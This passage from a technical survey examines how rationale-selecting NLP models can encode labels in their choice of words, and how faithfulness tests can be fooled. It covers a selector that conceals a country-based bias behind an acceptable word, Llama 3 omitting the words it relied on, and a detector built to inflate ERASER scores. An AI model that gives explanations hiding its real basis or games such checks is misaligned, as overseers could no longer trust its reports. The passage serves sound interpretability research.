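Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, address the code more directly. They describe a "dominant selector" that encodes the class in its choice of tokens and leaves the classifier with no significant reasoning to do. Their solution is a single transformer that classifies the full text and outputs a mask for each class. During training, they feed the masked text back into the same model and adjust the masks so that the selected part supports the correct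 class and the rest doesn't. They never update the model to classify masked texts better, so training doesn't teach it that a lone full stop means "positive".

The masks could still exploit associations that the classifier already has. For example, if the classifier tends to label nearly empty texts as negative, an almost empty rationale would appear to support a negative label. The design also gives up the original guarantee that unselected words can't affect the prediction, because the model predicts from the full text.

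## Why a rationale can be sufficient and still explain nothing

A sufficient rationale predicts the label as well as the whole text does, so it may seem that its words must contain the evidence. But a code can meet this condition with words that have nothing to do with the label:

1. A rationale R is sufficient for a text X if p(Y | R) = p(Y | X), where Y is the label.
2. R consists of the selected words and the fact that the selector picked them and left out the rest.
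3. The selector reads all of X, so its choice can depend on any evidence in the text, including words that it leaves out.
4. Suppose the selector works out p(Y | X) and makes a different selection for each value. Anyone who knows this rule can recover p(Y | X) from R. Because R comes entirely from X, it can't add anything further about the label, so p(Y | R) = p(Y | X).
5. Step 4 doesn't depend on what the words mean, so R is sufficient even if they are irrelevant.

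Puli and colleagues give the example of a model that has to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector picks the patient's height if the full record points to pneumonia and the patient's hair colour if it doesn't. The predictor can then be as accurate as a model that uses the full record, although neither height nor hair colour is a symptom of either illness.

### Which model judges sufficiency

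Nobody can observe p(Y | R) directly, so a model has to estimate it. The argument defeats some choices of model but not others.

Tests of sufficiency usually use the predictor that was trained alongside the selector. If the selector uses commas to mark negative reviews, this predictor has learned to output "negative" when it receives a comma, so the comma appears to be sufficient. Sufficiency measured this way therefore cannot show that a rationale explains the prediction.

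A researcher could instead train a new model on the rationales and their labels. As with ROAR, the new model can learn whatever the selection encodes, so the same objection applies to this version. Hsia and colleagues add that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

A model that trained only on full texts is harder to fool. It has seen commas in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it has no reason to output "negative" when it receives a comma alone. The argument fails here, at least for arbitrary codes. But a full-text model has weaknesses of its own. A rationale looks unlike anything in its training data, so its answer may be arbitrary. A code can also use words that the model already associates with the label, such as "terrible" for every negative review. (An independent predictor trained on randomly masked texts, such as EVAL-X, addresses only the first of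 these weaknesses.)

### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli and colleagues define encoding by separating the two parts of R in step 2. Let v be a set of positions in the text, let x_v be the words in those positions, and let S_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some positions v and words w that actually occur as rationales,

p(y | x_v = w, S_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = w)

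The right-hand side is the probability of the label given that the words are in the text. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector picked them. Formally, the label and the selection are dependent given the selected words. (The full definition requires this to happen with a probability above zero.)

For the comma in the earlier punctuation code, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so the selector encodes.

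Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The selected words must leave some doubt about whether the selector would pick them, and the fact that it picked them must give information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. Always picking the first three tokens fails the first condition because the choice never varies, and picking between two words at random fails the second because the choice is unrelated to the label.

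If a selector doesn't encode, a user can take the rationale at face value, because the selected words alone predict the label exactly as well as the rationale does. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property.

### Three coins and a hidden switch

The main example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, which each show 0 or 1. Coin c determines which of the other two the label y usually matches. With probability 0.9, y equals a if c is 1, or b if c is 0.

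Suppose the selector picks a whenever c is 1 and b whenever c is 0. The predictor receives one coin, guesses that y has the same value as that coin, and is right 90% of the time. No predictor could do better with all three coins, so the rationale is sufficient.

But the coin's value isn't that informative by itself. If someone knows only that a is 1, there are four equally likely possibilities:

| Coin c | Coin b | Coin that y copies | Probability that y = 1 |
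|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | a, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | b, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | b, which is 0 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.7, so guessing y from a alone is right 70% of the time. Knowing that the selector picked a reveals that c is 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%. In the definition above, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.7.

Coin c is a control-flow input, like the eleventh feature in the synthetic data described earlier. On its own it doesn't help predict y, which is 0 or 1 equally often whatever c shows. But a user who never sees c can't understand the rationale. If a is 0 and b is 1, turning c over changes the rationale from "b is 1" to "a is 0", and the predicted label changes with it. The user would see the explanation switch from one coin to the other although neither had changed.

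A rationale that included c with either a or b would not encode the predicted label, because the value of c would show why the selector had picked the other coin. However, Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours leaving out inputs like c.

Unlike in the height and hair colour example, the selected coin is real evidence, and the rationale leaves out only the reason it matters. This omission can still mislead people. Puli and colleagues take an example from Jethani and colleagues about predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the relevant evidence when a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray is more relevant when the level is normal. A doctor who sees only the X-ray would not learn that the troponin result had ruled out the heart scan.

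The proof by Jethani and colleagues assumes that each branch uses a different set of inputs, so the selected set identifies the branch. Ellinson and colleagues, who call the inputs that determine the branch "switch features", show that the problem can occur without this assumption. It can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues construct an attention model that predicts as well as possible but gives its highest attention weight to one of two inputs depending on a third. A rationale made from the input with the highest weight would omit the third input, although nobody trained a selector to omit it.

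They also found this kind of omission in text. They wrote short reviews in the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They then asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict the sentiment about the movie and select all the words it had relied on. With the first ending, the model selected only "hollow", and with the second, only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied.

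This result comes from one model with one prompt, and the model had no separate predictor to exchange a code with. But it does show that a selection can omit a control-flow input even when the instructions explicitly ask for everything relevant.

### The dominant selector

Sometimes the selected words seem to explain the label, but the selector inferred the label from other words. Jacovi and Goldberg call such a selector a "dominant selector". It uses one part of the text to determine the label, then passes the predictor another part that leads to the same label.

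In one invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but adds that the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly labels the review negative. It treats "Iran" as a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", partly because reviewers also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. But the selector was trained on human rationales, and people tend to avoid giving a country as their reason, so it selects "disappointed".

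The selector picks "disappointed" only after "Iran" has led it to a negative label, so "disappointed" is as informative to the predictor as "Iran". The model labeled the review negative because it mentions Iran, but a user would conclude that the model had misread "disappointed".

A sufficiency test would probably miss this, whichever of the three models judged the rationale. The comma code should fail the test when a full-text model is the judge, but that model is likely to treat "disappointed" as negative too. The selector still encodes the label by Puli and colleagues' definition, because "disappointed" is a stronger sign of a negative label when the selector picks it than when it merely appears in a review.

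Puli and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reviewer had a terrible day and then saw a film that was "not great". The selector reads the comment about the film but selects "terrible", which describes the day, because that word alone is a stronger sign of a negative review.

Hsia and colleagues built such a selector for film reviews. It first classifies the full review, then picks the words most typical of the predicted label, based on how often each word appears with each label in the training data. EVAL-X classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from ten of these words, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews. With 100 words, EVAL-X reached 92.4%.

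Hsia and colleagues count these rationales as encoded because the selector uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. This case is less clear-cut than that of a comma, since words typical of negative reviews are often good evidence that a review is negative. But a mixed review contains words typical of both labels, and this selector shows only those that support the prediction. If the classifier had predicted the opposite label, the rationale could have looked just as convincing.

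Jacovi and Goldberg compare two imaginary models that both give a positive label to a long, mixed review of a book holder. One selects only the word "nice", and the other selects enough text to summarize the review. If a user claims that the product's sturdiness made no difference to the decision, nobody can check this from "nice" alone. The claim seems easier to check against the longer rationale, but only if the selector chose that text before deciding on a label.

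### Does comprehensiveness solve the problem?

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes comprehensiveness as the remedy for degeneration. When a selector encodes the label in its choice of tokens, it leaves the evidence in the unselected text, where the adversary can use it to predict the label.

This is effective against the first-word or last-word code. In a ten-word review, the nine remaining words usually include most of the evidence, so the adversary will predict the label well and training will penalise the selector.

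Tests with readers also suggest that the remedy moves evidence into the rationale. Yu and colleagues showed people beer reviews with the selected words hidden and asked them to guess the sentiment. They compared the 2016 model with a label-aware selector trained against such an adversary. Readers said they lacked enough information for 43.5% of the reviews from the 2016 model and 54.0% of those from the label-aware selector. They guessed correctly 63.5% and 58.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the test did not measure whether the predictor uses the evidence it receives.

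The selector in the coin example encodes, yet it passes the comprehensiveness test perfectly. When c is 1, it selects a and leaves b and c. Coin b has no effect on y in this case, and c alone doesn't help predict y. When c is 0, it selects b, and the leftover a and c are equally uninformative. So no predictor can do better than chance on the leftover coins. Puli and colleagues prove that this selector gets the best possible score from evaluations that train a new model on the leftover inputs, whether they blank out the selected coin or delete it.

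They found the same pattern with images. Each image had two coloured patches and two photographs of a cat or dog, and the colour decided which photograph determined the label. For each selection method, they trained a new model on the patches it left out and measured the model's loss, which is about 0.69 for random guessing. A higher loss is better because it means that less evidence remained in those patches.

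| Selection | Encodes the label? | Loss on the leftover patches |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | no | 0.69 |
| Relevant photograph without the colour | yes | 0.69 |
| Always the bottom photograph | no | 0.59 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | 0.51 |

The test correctly gave the position code the worst score. But it couldn't distinguish the selection that left out the colour from the one that included it, and it ranked both above a fixed selection that can't encode anything.

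A selector can also satisfy the condition by sending the evidence and a code together. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a selector that picks the first word of a text for a positive label and the first two words for a negative one. If the selector adds all the informative words to this signal, the leftover text no longer predicts the label, but the predictor can still ignore the added words and decode the signal. They point out that the longer rationale even helps disguise the code, because it looks more reasonable.

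For the invented review, the rationale might be "poured amber", "thin head" and "would not buy". It contains all the evidence a reader would want, but the predictor could still base its output on "poured amber" alone. Comprehensiveness therefore limits which evidence a selector can leave out, but not how the predictor uses the text it receives.

### Raising the scores without changing the rationales

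The ERASER scores are computed by running the original model on both the rationale and the leftover text. In the coin example, a model that handled missing coins correctly would give its predicted label a probability of 0.9 with all three coins, 0.7 with the selected coin alone and 0.5 with the other two. The comprehensiveness score would be 0.4, the highest possible unless the model falls below chance. The sufficiency score would be 0.2, which is some sign of a problem, but ordinary missing evidence could produce the same score.

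Real models are less dependable on partial inputs. Hsia and colleagues show that a model can get much better ERASER scores while its predictions and rationales for normal texts stay the same. They add a second network, a detector, that recognises whether an input is a full text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the rationale was meant to explain. The combined model then responds as follows:

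- If the input is a full text, it runs the original classifier.
- If the input is a rationale, it gives the corresponding label a probability of 1.
- If the input is leftover text, it gives the corresponding label a probability of 0.

On film reviews, the detector identified the type of input correctly 85% to 94% of the time, depending on how the rationales were chosen. For rationales chosen by attention weights, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score for the classifier's predictions stayed at 92.4 out of 100. For randomly chosen words, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, much higher than LIME's 0.38 without the detector, even though random words don't explain how the classifier works.

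Subtracting the sufficiency score from the comprehensiveness score cancels the term for the full text and leaves m(r)_j − m(x \ r)_j. The result measures how much the rationale and the leftover text differ, and it can't exceed 1. Across four ways of choosing rationales, its average ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

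This trick shows that the scores depend heavily on a model's behavior on fragments of text, which may have little to do with its behavior on full texts. The trick was deliberate, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such models. It also doesn't involve a code in the selection, since the rationales never changed. Using the original model as the judge avoids the argument about arbitrary codes, but good scores from it are still weak evidence that a rationale explains anything.

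### Faithful to the predictor or to the whole model

People disagree about how to describe the failure. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the causes of a decision. By this standard, a rationale consisting only of a full stop is faithful, because the predictor received nothing else. They object that it is misaligned, meaning it works differently from how a reader would expect.

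"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" describes two ways readers could reasonably understand a highlight: as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything needed to make one, or as evidence that supports a decision already made. A model that selects first and predicts second can't guarantee either. The selector may predict the label before it picks any words, so that the true order is predict, select and predict again.

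Puli and colleagues, by contrast, say that encoding explanations are not faithful, because unselected inputs control what the selector picks. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what the explanation should be faithful to. When the selected rationale is just a full stop, it accurately shows what the predictor used but is a very poor account of what the selector and predictor did together. Since users see one model and one decision, an explanation faithful to the combined system is closer to what they need.

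Jacovi and Goldberg argue against requiring rationales to look convincing to people, because a user wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. The Iran example supports them, since training on human rationales led the selector to replace a disturbing reason with an acceptable one, which made the rationale look better but concealed the bias.

### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

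Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative is "predict-select-verify". The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then picks some words, and the predictor has to output the same label from those words alone. A code in the selection can't determine the decision, because the predictor makes it before the selector picks any words.

This also avoids losing accuracy by predicting from only part of the text. On one set of film reviews, three methods that select text before predicting made 13% to 22% more errors than comparable models that used the full reviews.

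Many different selections could pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest letting the user ask why the model predicted one label rather than another. The user picks the other label and highlights words that seem to support it. If the predictor outputs that label from those words, the method searches for the smallest addition that changes the output back to the original label.

An automatic version was demonstrated on a news story about faulty Siemens phones, which the model had wrongly classed as science and technology instead of business. The model classed the story correctly without its headline, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the mistake. This helps with debugging because it identifies specific words that push the model towards the wrong label.

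The guarantee is narrower than it may appear. Jacovi and Goldberg say that dominant selectors become impossible, and the selector can indeed no longer cause the decision. But "disappointed" could still pass the check for the Iran review if the predictor labels that word alone as negative. The user would then have real evidence for a negative label but not know that "Iran" had determined it. Zheng and colleagues also object that the method runs the predictor on texts with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

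Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025) developed a related method in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. A network reads the full text and outputs a label and a selection of words. It then labels the text again with the unselected words replaced, and training penalises it if the label changes or the selection is long. They distinguish three kinds of selection: those that preserve the label when a fixed mask token replaces the other words, when random words replace them, and when any values within a set range replace them.

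On film reviews, random words are a more demanding test than mask tokens. With mask tokens, the network selected 29% of the text on average and kept its label in 98% of cases. With random words, it needed about 50% of the text and kept its label in 96% of cases. Its accuracy on full reviews fell by less than one percentage point in both versions.

These figures share a weakness with the original design, because the network that tests the selection was trained on its own selections. It could learn to classify a text as negative when everything but a comma is masked, and the comma would then count as sufficient. The label would still come from the full review, so the code would affect only the explanation. Bassan and colleagues also ran a search method called SIS on a classifier that had not been trained on selections. When the rest of the text was replaced with mask tokens, the SIS selections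 kept the label in 98% of the film reviews and used only 23% of the text. SIS took about 15 seconds per review, compared with a thousandth of a second for the network trained on selections, so the main benefit of that training on this task was speed.

### Explaining the selector

Zheng and colleagues think that the rationale should come before the prediction, but that it can't count as an explanation unless people understand how the selector chose it. In their example where the selector picks the first one or two words, it gets the label from an ordinary classifier that nobody can interpret. The whole model is therefore as opaque as that classifier, even though it looks like a rationale model.

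Two changes make the problem harder to notice. First, the selector picks the three most positive words if the hidden classifier's label is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative, so the rationales look sensible. Second, a single network learns to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selector. The finished model then contains no separate classifier that would arouse suspicion, but the decision still happens inside the selector.

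A rationale can be compared to the internal features that an image classifier computes just before its output. Those features also determine the prediction and form meaningful groups, but people rarely treat them as an explanation because a black-box network produces them. A rationale is easier to mistake for an explanation because it consists of readable words.

To test how well people can understand real selectors, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They tested two models and kept only replacements that left the predicted label unchanged. The rationale still changed in 23% of cases for a model of the 2016 type and in 34% for a model with a smooth selection step. In the second model, more than 70% of those changes affected words other than the one replaced.

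Graduate students who knew machine learning also tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, after studying ten examples of the model's choices. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would produce. These results suggest that the selectors were hard to predict, but they aren't evidence of a code. A sentence may contain several equally good words, and a small edit could change the selector's choice from one to another without revealing anything about the label.

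Understanding the whole selector is a demanding requirement, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for it. Puli and colleagues' definition suggests a weaker one. If the selection adds nothing to what the selected words say about the label, a user can rely on those words as evidence without knowing why the selector preferred them to others. This would rule out both of Zheng and colleagues' constructed selectors but allow a selector that switches between equally good synonyms. (Puli and colleagues turn the definition into a measure of encoding, ENCODE-METER, and a score that penalises it, STRIPE-X.)

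### Explaining data or explaining a model

Some of the disagreement comes from two different aims. A researcher may want to know which words in a review indicate that people liked the beer, which is a question about the data. A user disputing a decision wants to know which words led this model to its output. Liu and colleagues say the 2016 design serves the first aim, so they ask whether a rationale is faithful to the dataset as well as to the model's prediction.

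A rationale can explain the data well but not the model, or the reverse. "Disappointed" is reasonable evidence that a film review is negative, so it may be an acceptable explanation of the data, but it is misleading about a model that relied on "Iran". If a classifier treats commas as a sign of a negative review, a comma is a good explanation of that classifier but useless for explaining the reviews.

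Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding applies whether a rationale is meant to explain the true labels or a model's predictions. To explain a model, they replace the true labels with labels drawn from the model's own predictions for full texts. In a rationale model, the selector and the predictor produce those predictions together. If the selector picks a full stop because of the description of the beer, the combined model's output depends on that description, even though the predictor responds to the full stop. The presence of a full stop in a review is then much weaker evidence of the output than the selector's choice of it, so the selector still encodes.

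## Reading the label from the mask and shuffling the selection

There are two fairly direct ways to look for a code in a trained model. One is to try to predict the label from the mask alone, without the selected words, which shows whether the mask contains the label. The other is to change the selection and see how the predictor's output changes, which can show whether the predictor uses that information.

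### Predicting the decision from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg ran the mask-only test on three models: the 2016 model, a 2019 model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov that also trains its two parts jointly, and FRESH, which trains them in sequence. They trained a recurrent network to predict each model's decision from only the mask, a string such as 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0. The table shows the network's performance in per cent, with a dash where they could not get training to converge.

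| Dataset | Chance | 2016 model | 2019 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (twenty topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

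Predictions from the mask beat chance in every case except the 2016 model on medical trials. Among the two-class tasks, the gap was largest on IMDB, where 69.1% of the predictions were right. If the two decisions are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 0.11 of the one bit of information in each decision. A better network might extract more from the same masks. But a code as simple as picking the first or last word should be easy to read and give a score near 100%, so these models probably hadn't learned one.

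Chance is also a rather weak baseline. The mask has one entry per token, so it reveals the length of the text, which may differ between news topics. If a model outputs one label more often than the others, a network can also beat chance by always predicting that label. A network that received only a zero for each token would be a better baseline, because it could use text length and label frequencies but not the selection.

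### Counting punctuation and capitals

A mask-only classifier can miss the comma and full stop code, because a comma may appear anywhere in a review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore trained a second classifier on the rationale's length and its number of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and a few other characters. They also used a better baseline this time, the same features taken from the full text.

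| Dataset | Full text | 2016 model | 2019 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |
| AGNews | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |

On AGNews, the score is 46.8%, about five percentage points above the 41.4% baseline from counts over the full stories. That baseline is already well above the 25% expected by chance, presumably because writers punctuate different kinds of news differently. Comparing the score only with chance would therefore overstate how much the selection adds.

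Still, the counts were more informative after selection in every case. The selector could be encoding the label, but sensible choices could have the same effect. For example, a selector that picks company names from business stories will pass on a lot of capital letters. The counts also include the rationale's length, so some of the gain may be unrelated to punctuation.

### Why a readable mask doesn't prove a code

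According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the mask-only result shows that the predictor is not guaranteed to ignore the signal, but it does not "prove" that the predictor uses it.

The results for FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, support this caution. The mask predicted FRESH's decisions better than chance on all six datasets, even though the snippets hide most information about position. On medical trials, it predicted them better than the jointly trained 2016 model's mask predicted that model's decisions. So a mask can contain information about the decision even when the predictor has little access to that information.

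On IMDB, the 2016 model's masks revealed much more about the label than FRESH's did (69.1% compared with 54.2%). Joint training would produce such a gap if it taught the selector to partly encode the label in its choice of tokens. But FRESH keeps a fixed share of each text, while the 2016 model lets the share vary, so the gap may partly reflect real differences in how much evidence reviews contain.

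Genuine evidence can also appear in different places for different labels. Suppose satisfied reviewers open with their verdict and disappointed ones end with it. A selector that always picks the verdict will select from the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. The mask would reveal the label even if the predictor relied entirely on the words.

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) found something similar in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*. They added a small rectangle to half of their images and trained a selector and a classifier to detect it. The selector hid most unaltered images completely, and in altered images it revealed only the area around the rectangle. The size of the revealed area therefore strongly predicted the label, although the selector had picked exactly the evidence a person would want to see.

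### Mask shape in image evaluation

The same ambiguity affects methods for evaluating explanations of image classifiers. ROAR, for example, removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and retrains a classifier on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation is supposed to have found the important pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the shape of the removed area can distort this result. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal, with some filler in the gaps. Then:

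I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits that A reveals about B, and a vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The left-hand side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add for someone who knows the mask, the second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who has x′. A fixed filler colour makes the gaps visible, so x′ already reveals the mask and the third term is zero. All the information in the mask then counts towards the classifier's accuracy.

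Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole on the same side. The terms on the right-hand side are then 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the retrained classifier can still label every image correctly. The explanation therefore scores very badly even though it marks exactly the correct pixels.

The formula also applies to a rationale with blanks left in place. The predictor can recover the mask from the blanks, so the rationale contains the information in the mask plus whatever the words add.

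In *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), a preprint of the same work, Rong and colleagues measured how much masks reveal in practice by training a network on the masks alone. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one explanation method, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that received the full images. These masks came from standard methods for explaining an ordinary classifier, so no selector and predictor had trained together to develop a code, yet the masks still contained nearly all the class information.

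The shape of a mask probably reveals less in text than in images, because removed pixels can trace the outline of an object, while gaps in a sentence don't form a recognizable shape. Outlines matter a lot for some images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that covering sunglasses or an obelisk with a black or grey patch of exactly the same shape reduced accuracy much less than using a masking method designed to hide the shape.

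Rong and colleagues address this by filling each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to find. Rankings of explanation methods then became more consistent, with the correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first rising from about zero to 0.59. This suggests that information in the masks had caused much of the earlier disagreement.

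### A proposed test: swapping masks and words

Testing whether a predictor uses the mask requires changing the mask or the words and seeing which one the prediction follows. No published experiment seems to do this by swapping masks between texts in a trained rationale model. Carton and colleagues swapped masks between comments, but they did it during training to stop their second predictor from reading the gaps. The design below is therefore a proposal, though parts of it have precedents.

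The test needs only the trained selector and predictor:

1. Run the selector on every review and record the mask, the selected words and the predicted label.
2. Pair each review with two donor reviews of the same length, one with the same predicted label and one with the opposite label.
3. Give the review a donor's mask and run the predictor on the result.
4. Restore the review's own mask, but fill the selected slots with the words that the selector picked from the opposite-label donor.
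5. Restore the original words, then delete the gaps between them. Separately, keep the gaps and shuffle the words among the selected slots.

Step 4 should use the donor's *selected* words. Filling the slots with whatever words the donor has in those positions would produce the same input as giving the donor this review's mask, which would only repeat step 3 with the two reviews' roles swapped.

Take the invented review again, "poured amber , thin head . would not buy again". Under the first-word or last-word code, the predictor receives "again" in slot 10 and outputs "negative". An honest selector sends "would not buy" in slots 7 to 9. The two should respond quite differently:

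| Change | First-word or last-word code | Honest selector |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from a review with the same label | same prediction | less certain, as evidence is often lost |
| Mask from a review with the opposite label | prediction flips | less certain, but no regular flip |
| Selected words from a review with the opposite label | same prediction | prediction flips |
| Gaps deleted | position lost, so accuracy near 50% | little change |
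| Selected words shuffled among their slots | same prediction | little change, unless word order matters |

With a positive review's mask, the coded selection becomes "poured" in slot 1, and the predictor outputs "positive". If the honest selector's mask came from a review where it had selected slots 1 to 3, the predictor would receive "poured amber ,", which is weak evidence for either label. Putting "delicious" in slot 10 would leave the prediction from the coded selection at "negative". The prediction from the honest selection should change to "positive" if "would buy again" is put in slots 7 to 9.

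Replacing the words is especially useful for detecting the disguised code that Zheng and colleagues describe, where the selector passes on all the evidence plus a signal in the first one or two words. If the predictor uses only the signal, replacing every other selected word with praise would not change a negative prediction.

### Accuracy alone isn't enough

The drop in accuracy after swapping masks at random would be hard to interpret, though the test is simpler. Half of the random donors would share the review's label, so accuracy with a perfect position code would fall to 50% instead of 0%. An honest selector's accuracy would also fall, because the new mask would often miss the evidence. It might not fall all the way to chance, because random words can contain some evidence, as they did in Yu and colleagues' beer reviews.

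The same problem arises in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), where a model writes the explanation instead of selecting it from the text. In the paper's control experiment, each explanation is paired with a random claim out of eight, and accuracy falls to about the chance level of 12.5%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model reads the explanation's content. The fall is evidence that the model uses the explanation, but random pairing would cause the same fall if the explanation encoded the claim arbitrarily.

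So it matters which way the predictions move. If each text gets its mask from an example with the opposite label, a predictor that relies on a position code should get nearly every label wrong, while one that relies on the words should do no worse than chance. A real model may use both, and the share of predictions that follow the mask when it conflicts with the words would give a rough idea of how much the model relies on each.

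### Unfamiliar inputs

The main difficulty with these tests is that the predictor has only received its own selector's choices. It may never have received "poured amber ," as a rationale, and it might predict "negative" for any unfamiliar input. A changed prediction could therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar input rather than evidence of a code.

Both kinds of donor produce unfamiliar inputs, so if predictions stay the same with masks from the same class but flip with masks from the other class, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the flips. The comparison is less clear if the real evidence sits in different places for different labels. A same-label mask is then more likely to select the verdict, so accuracy would be higher with same-label donors even without a code. Replacing the words can separate these cases, since a predictor that relies on the words should follow a positive verdict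 even when it appears where negative verdicts usually do.

Trying the test on a model with a known code would also help. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) and *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) both plant one by training a selector to pick the first token of every text in one class and never to pick it in the other, until it does this with a chosen accuracy. They then use the selector as a deliberately bad starting point for joint training. For a control, one could instead freeze the selector and train a predictor on its choices. If swapping masks didn't flip that predictor's output, a negative result on an ordinary model would mean very little.

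Zhmoginov and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, on images. They combined handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with four solid rectangles that had nothing to do with the label. The selector learned to reveal the rectangles, often without any part of the digit, and the classifier still got about 99% of the images right. When they also uncovered a random patch of each image, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, where guessing would give 20%.

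Unlike swapping masks, this change keeps all the original evidence and only adds to it, so a classifier that relies on that evidence is less likely to fail. The text version would be to reveal a few extra words at random. This would disrupt the first-word or last-word code only when one of the extra words was at the wrong end of the review, so the test should deliberately include the first and last words.

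Unfamiliar inputs may still explain some of the fall in accuracy. When Zhmoginov and colleagues trained the classifier further on images with the extra patches, its accuracy on the worst digit rose to 70.3%. The classifier may have adapted to the patches, but it may also have learned to use the code despite them, or to use digit pixels that they uncovered. The improvement doesn't show how the original classifier worked, because further training changed it. When the researchers instead added the patches throughout training, the selector mostly revealed the digits, and average accuracy with random patches stayed above 93%.

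### Deleting gaps and changing the order

Deleting the gaps is the easiest of these changes to make. Under the first-word or last-word code, a predictor that checks only slot 1 would then label every review positive. But codes based on punctuation or the number of tokens would still work, so a good result would rule out only codes that depend on position.

Another option is to keep the selected words in place and fill the gaps with other words, much as Ellinson and colleagues fill them with random values during training. On their synthetic data, the resulting model correctly selected the control-flow feature in a median of 100% of cases, far more often than INVASE, and still did so in more than 99.4% of cases when the features were strongly correlated. They argue that a predictor could detect the replacements only by learning how the features normally go together. Detecting them would be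 easier in text, where "would not buy" stands out among random words.

Shuffling the selected words tests whether the predictor needs them in order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested models on extracting answers to competition mathematics problems from altered versions of the reasoning that language models write before answering. Scores were between 62% and 90% when the words were in random order, but below 3% when random words of similar frequency replaced them. A model can therefore depend heavily on which words are present and much less on their order. These models had no selector, so the result doesn't show whether a selector encodes the label in its choice of words.

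A predictor that stays accurate after shuffling could therefore be using the selected words, or it could be ignoring them and reading the label from the mask. If accuracy drops, the predictor might simply need word order, because "not good, just cheap" and "good, not just cheap" contain the same words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) uses a more gradual version of the test that shuffles blocks of several words and keeps the order within each block. Blocks of three could keep "would not buy" intact while moving it relative to other selected phrases.

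A single shuffle may also leave an important phrase intact by chance. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) deals with this by shuffling each example several times and counting how many versions still get the correct label. The same approach would work for short rationales, as long as the selector doesn't run again on the shuffled text. Otherwise, a change in the selection could cause the change in the prediction. The synonym experiment by Zheng and colleagues doesn't test for a code because they ran the selector again after changing the text.

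### Picking misleading words on purpose

Swapping masks and words is a poor way to detect the comma and full stop code. A donor's mask will rarely select the right punctuation mark, and replacing a comma with a full stop should flip the prediction, just as replacing criticism with praise would flip a prediction based on the words' meaning.

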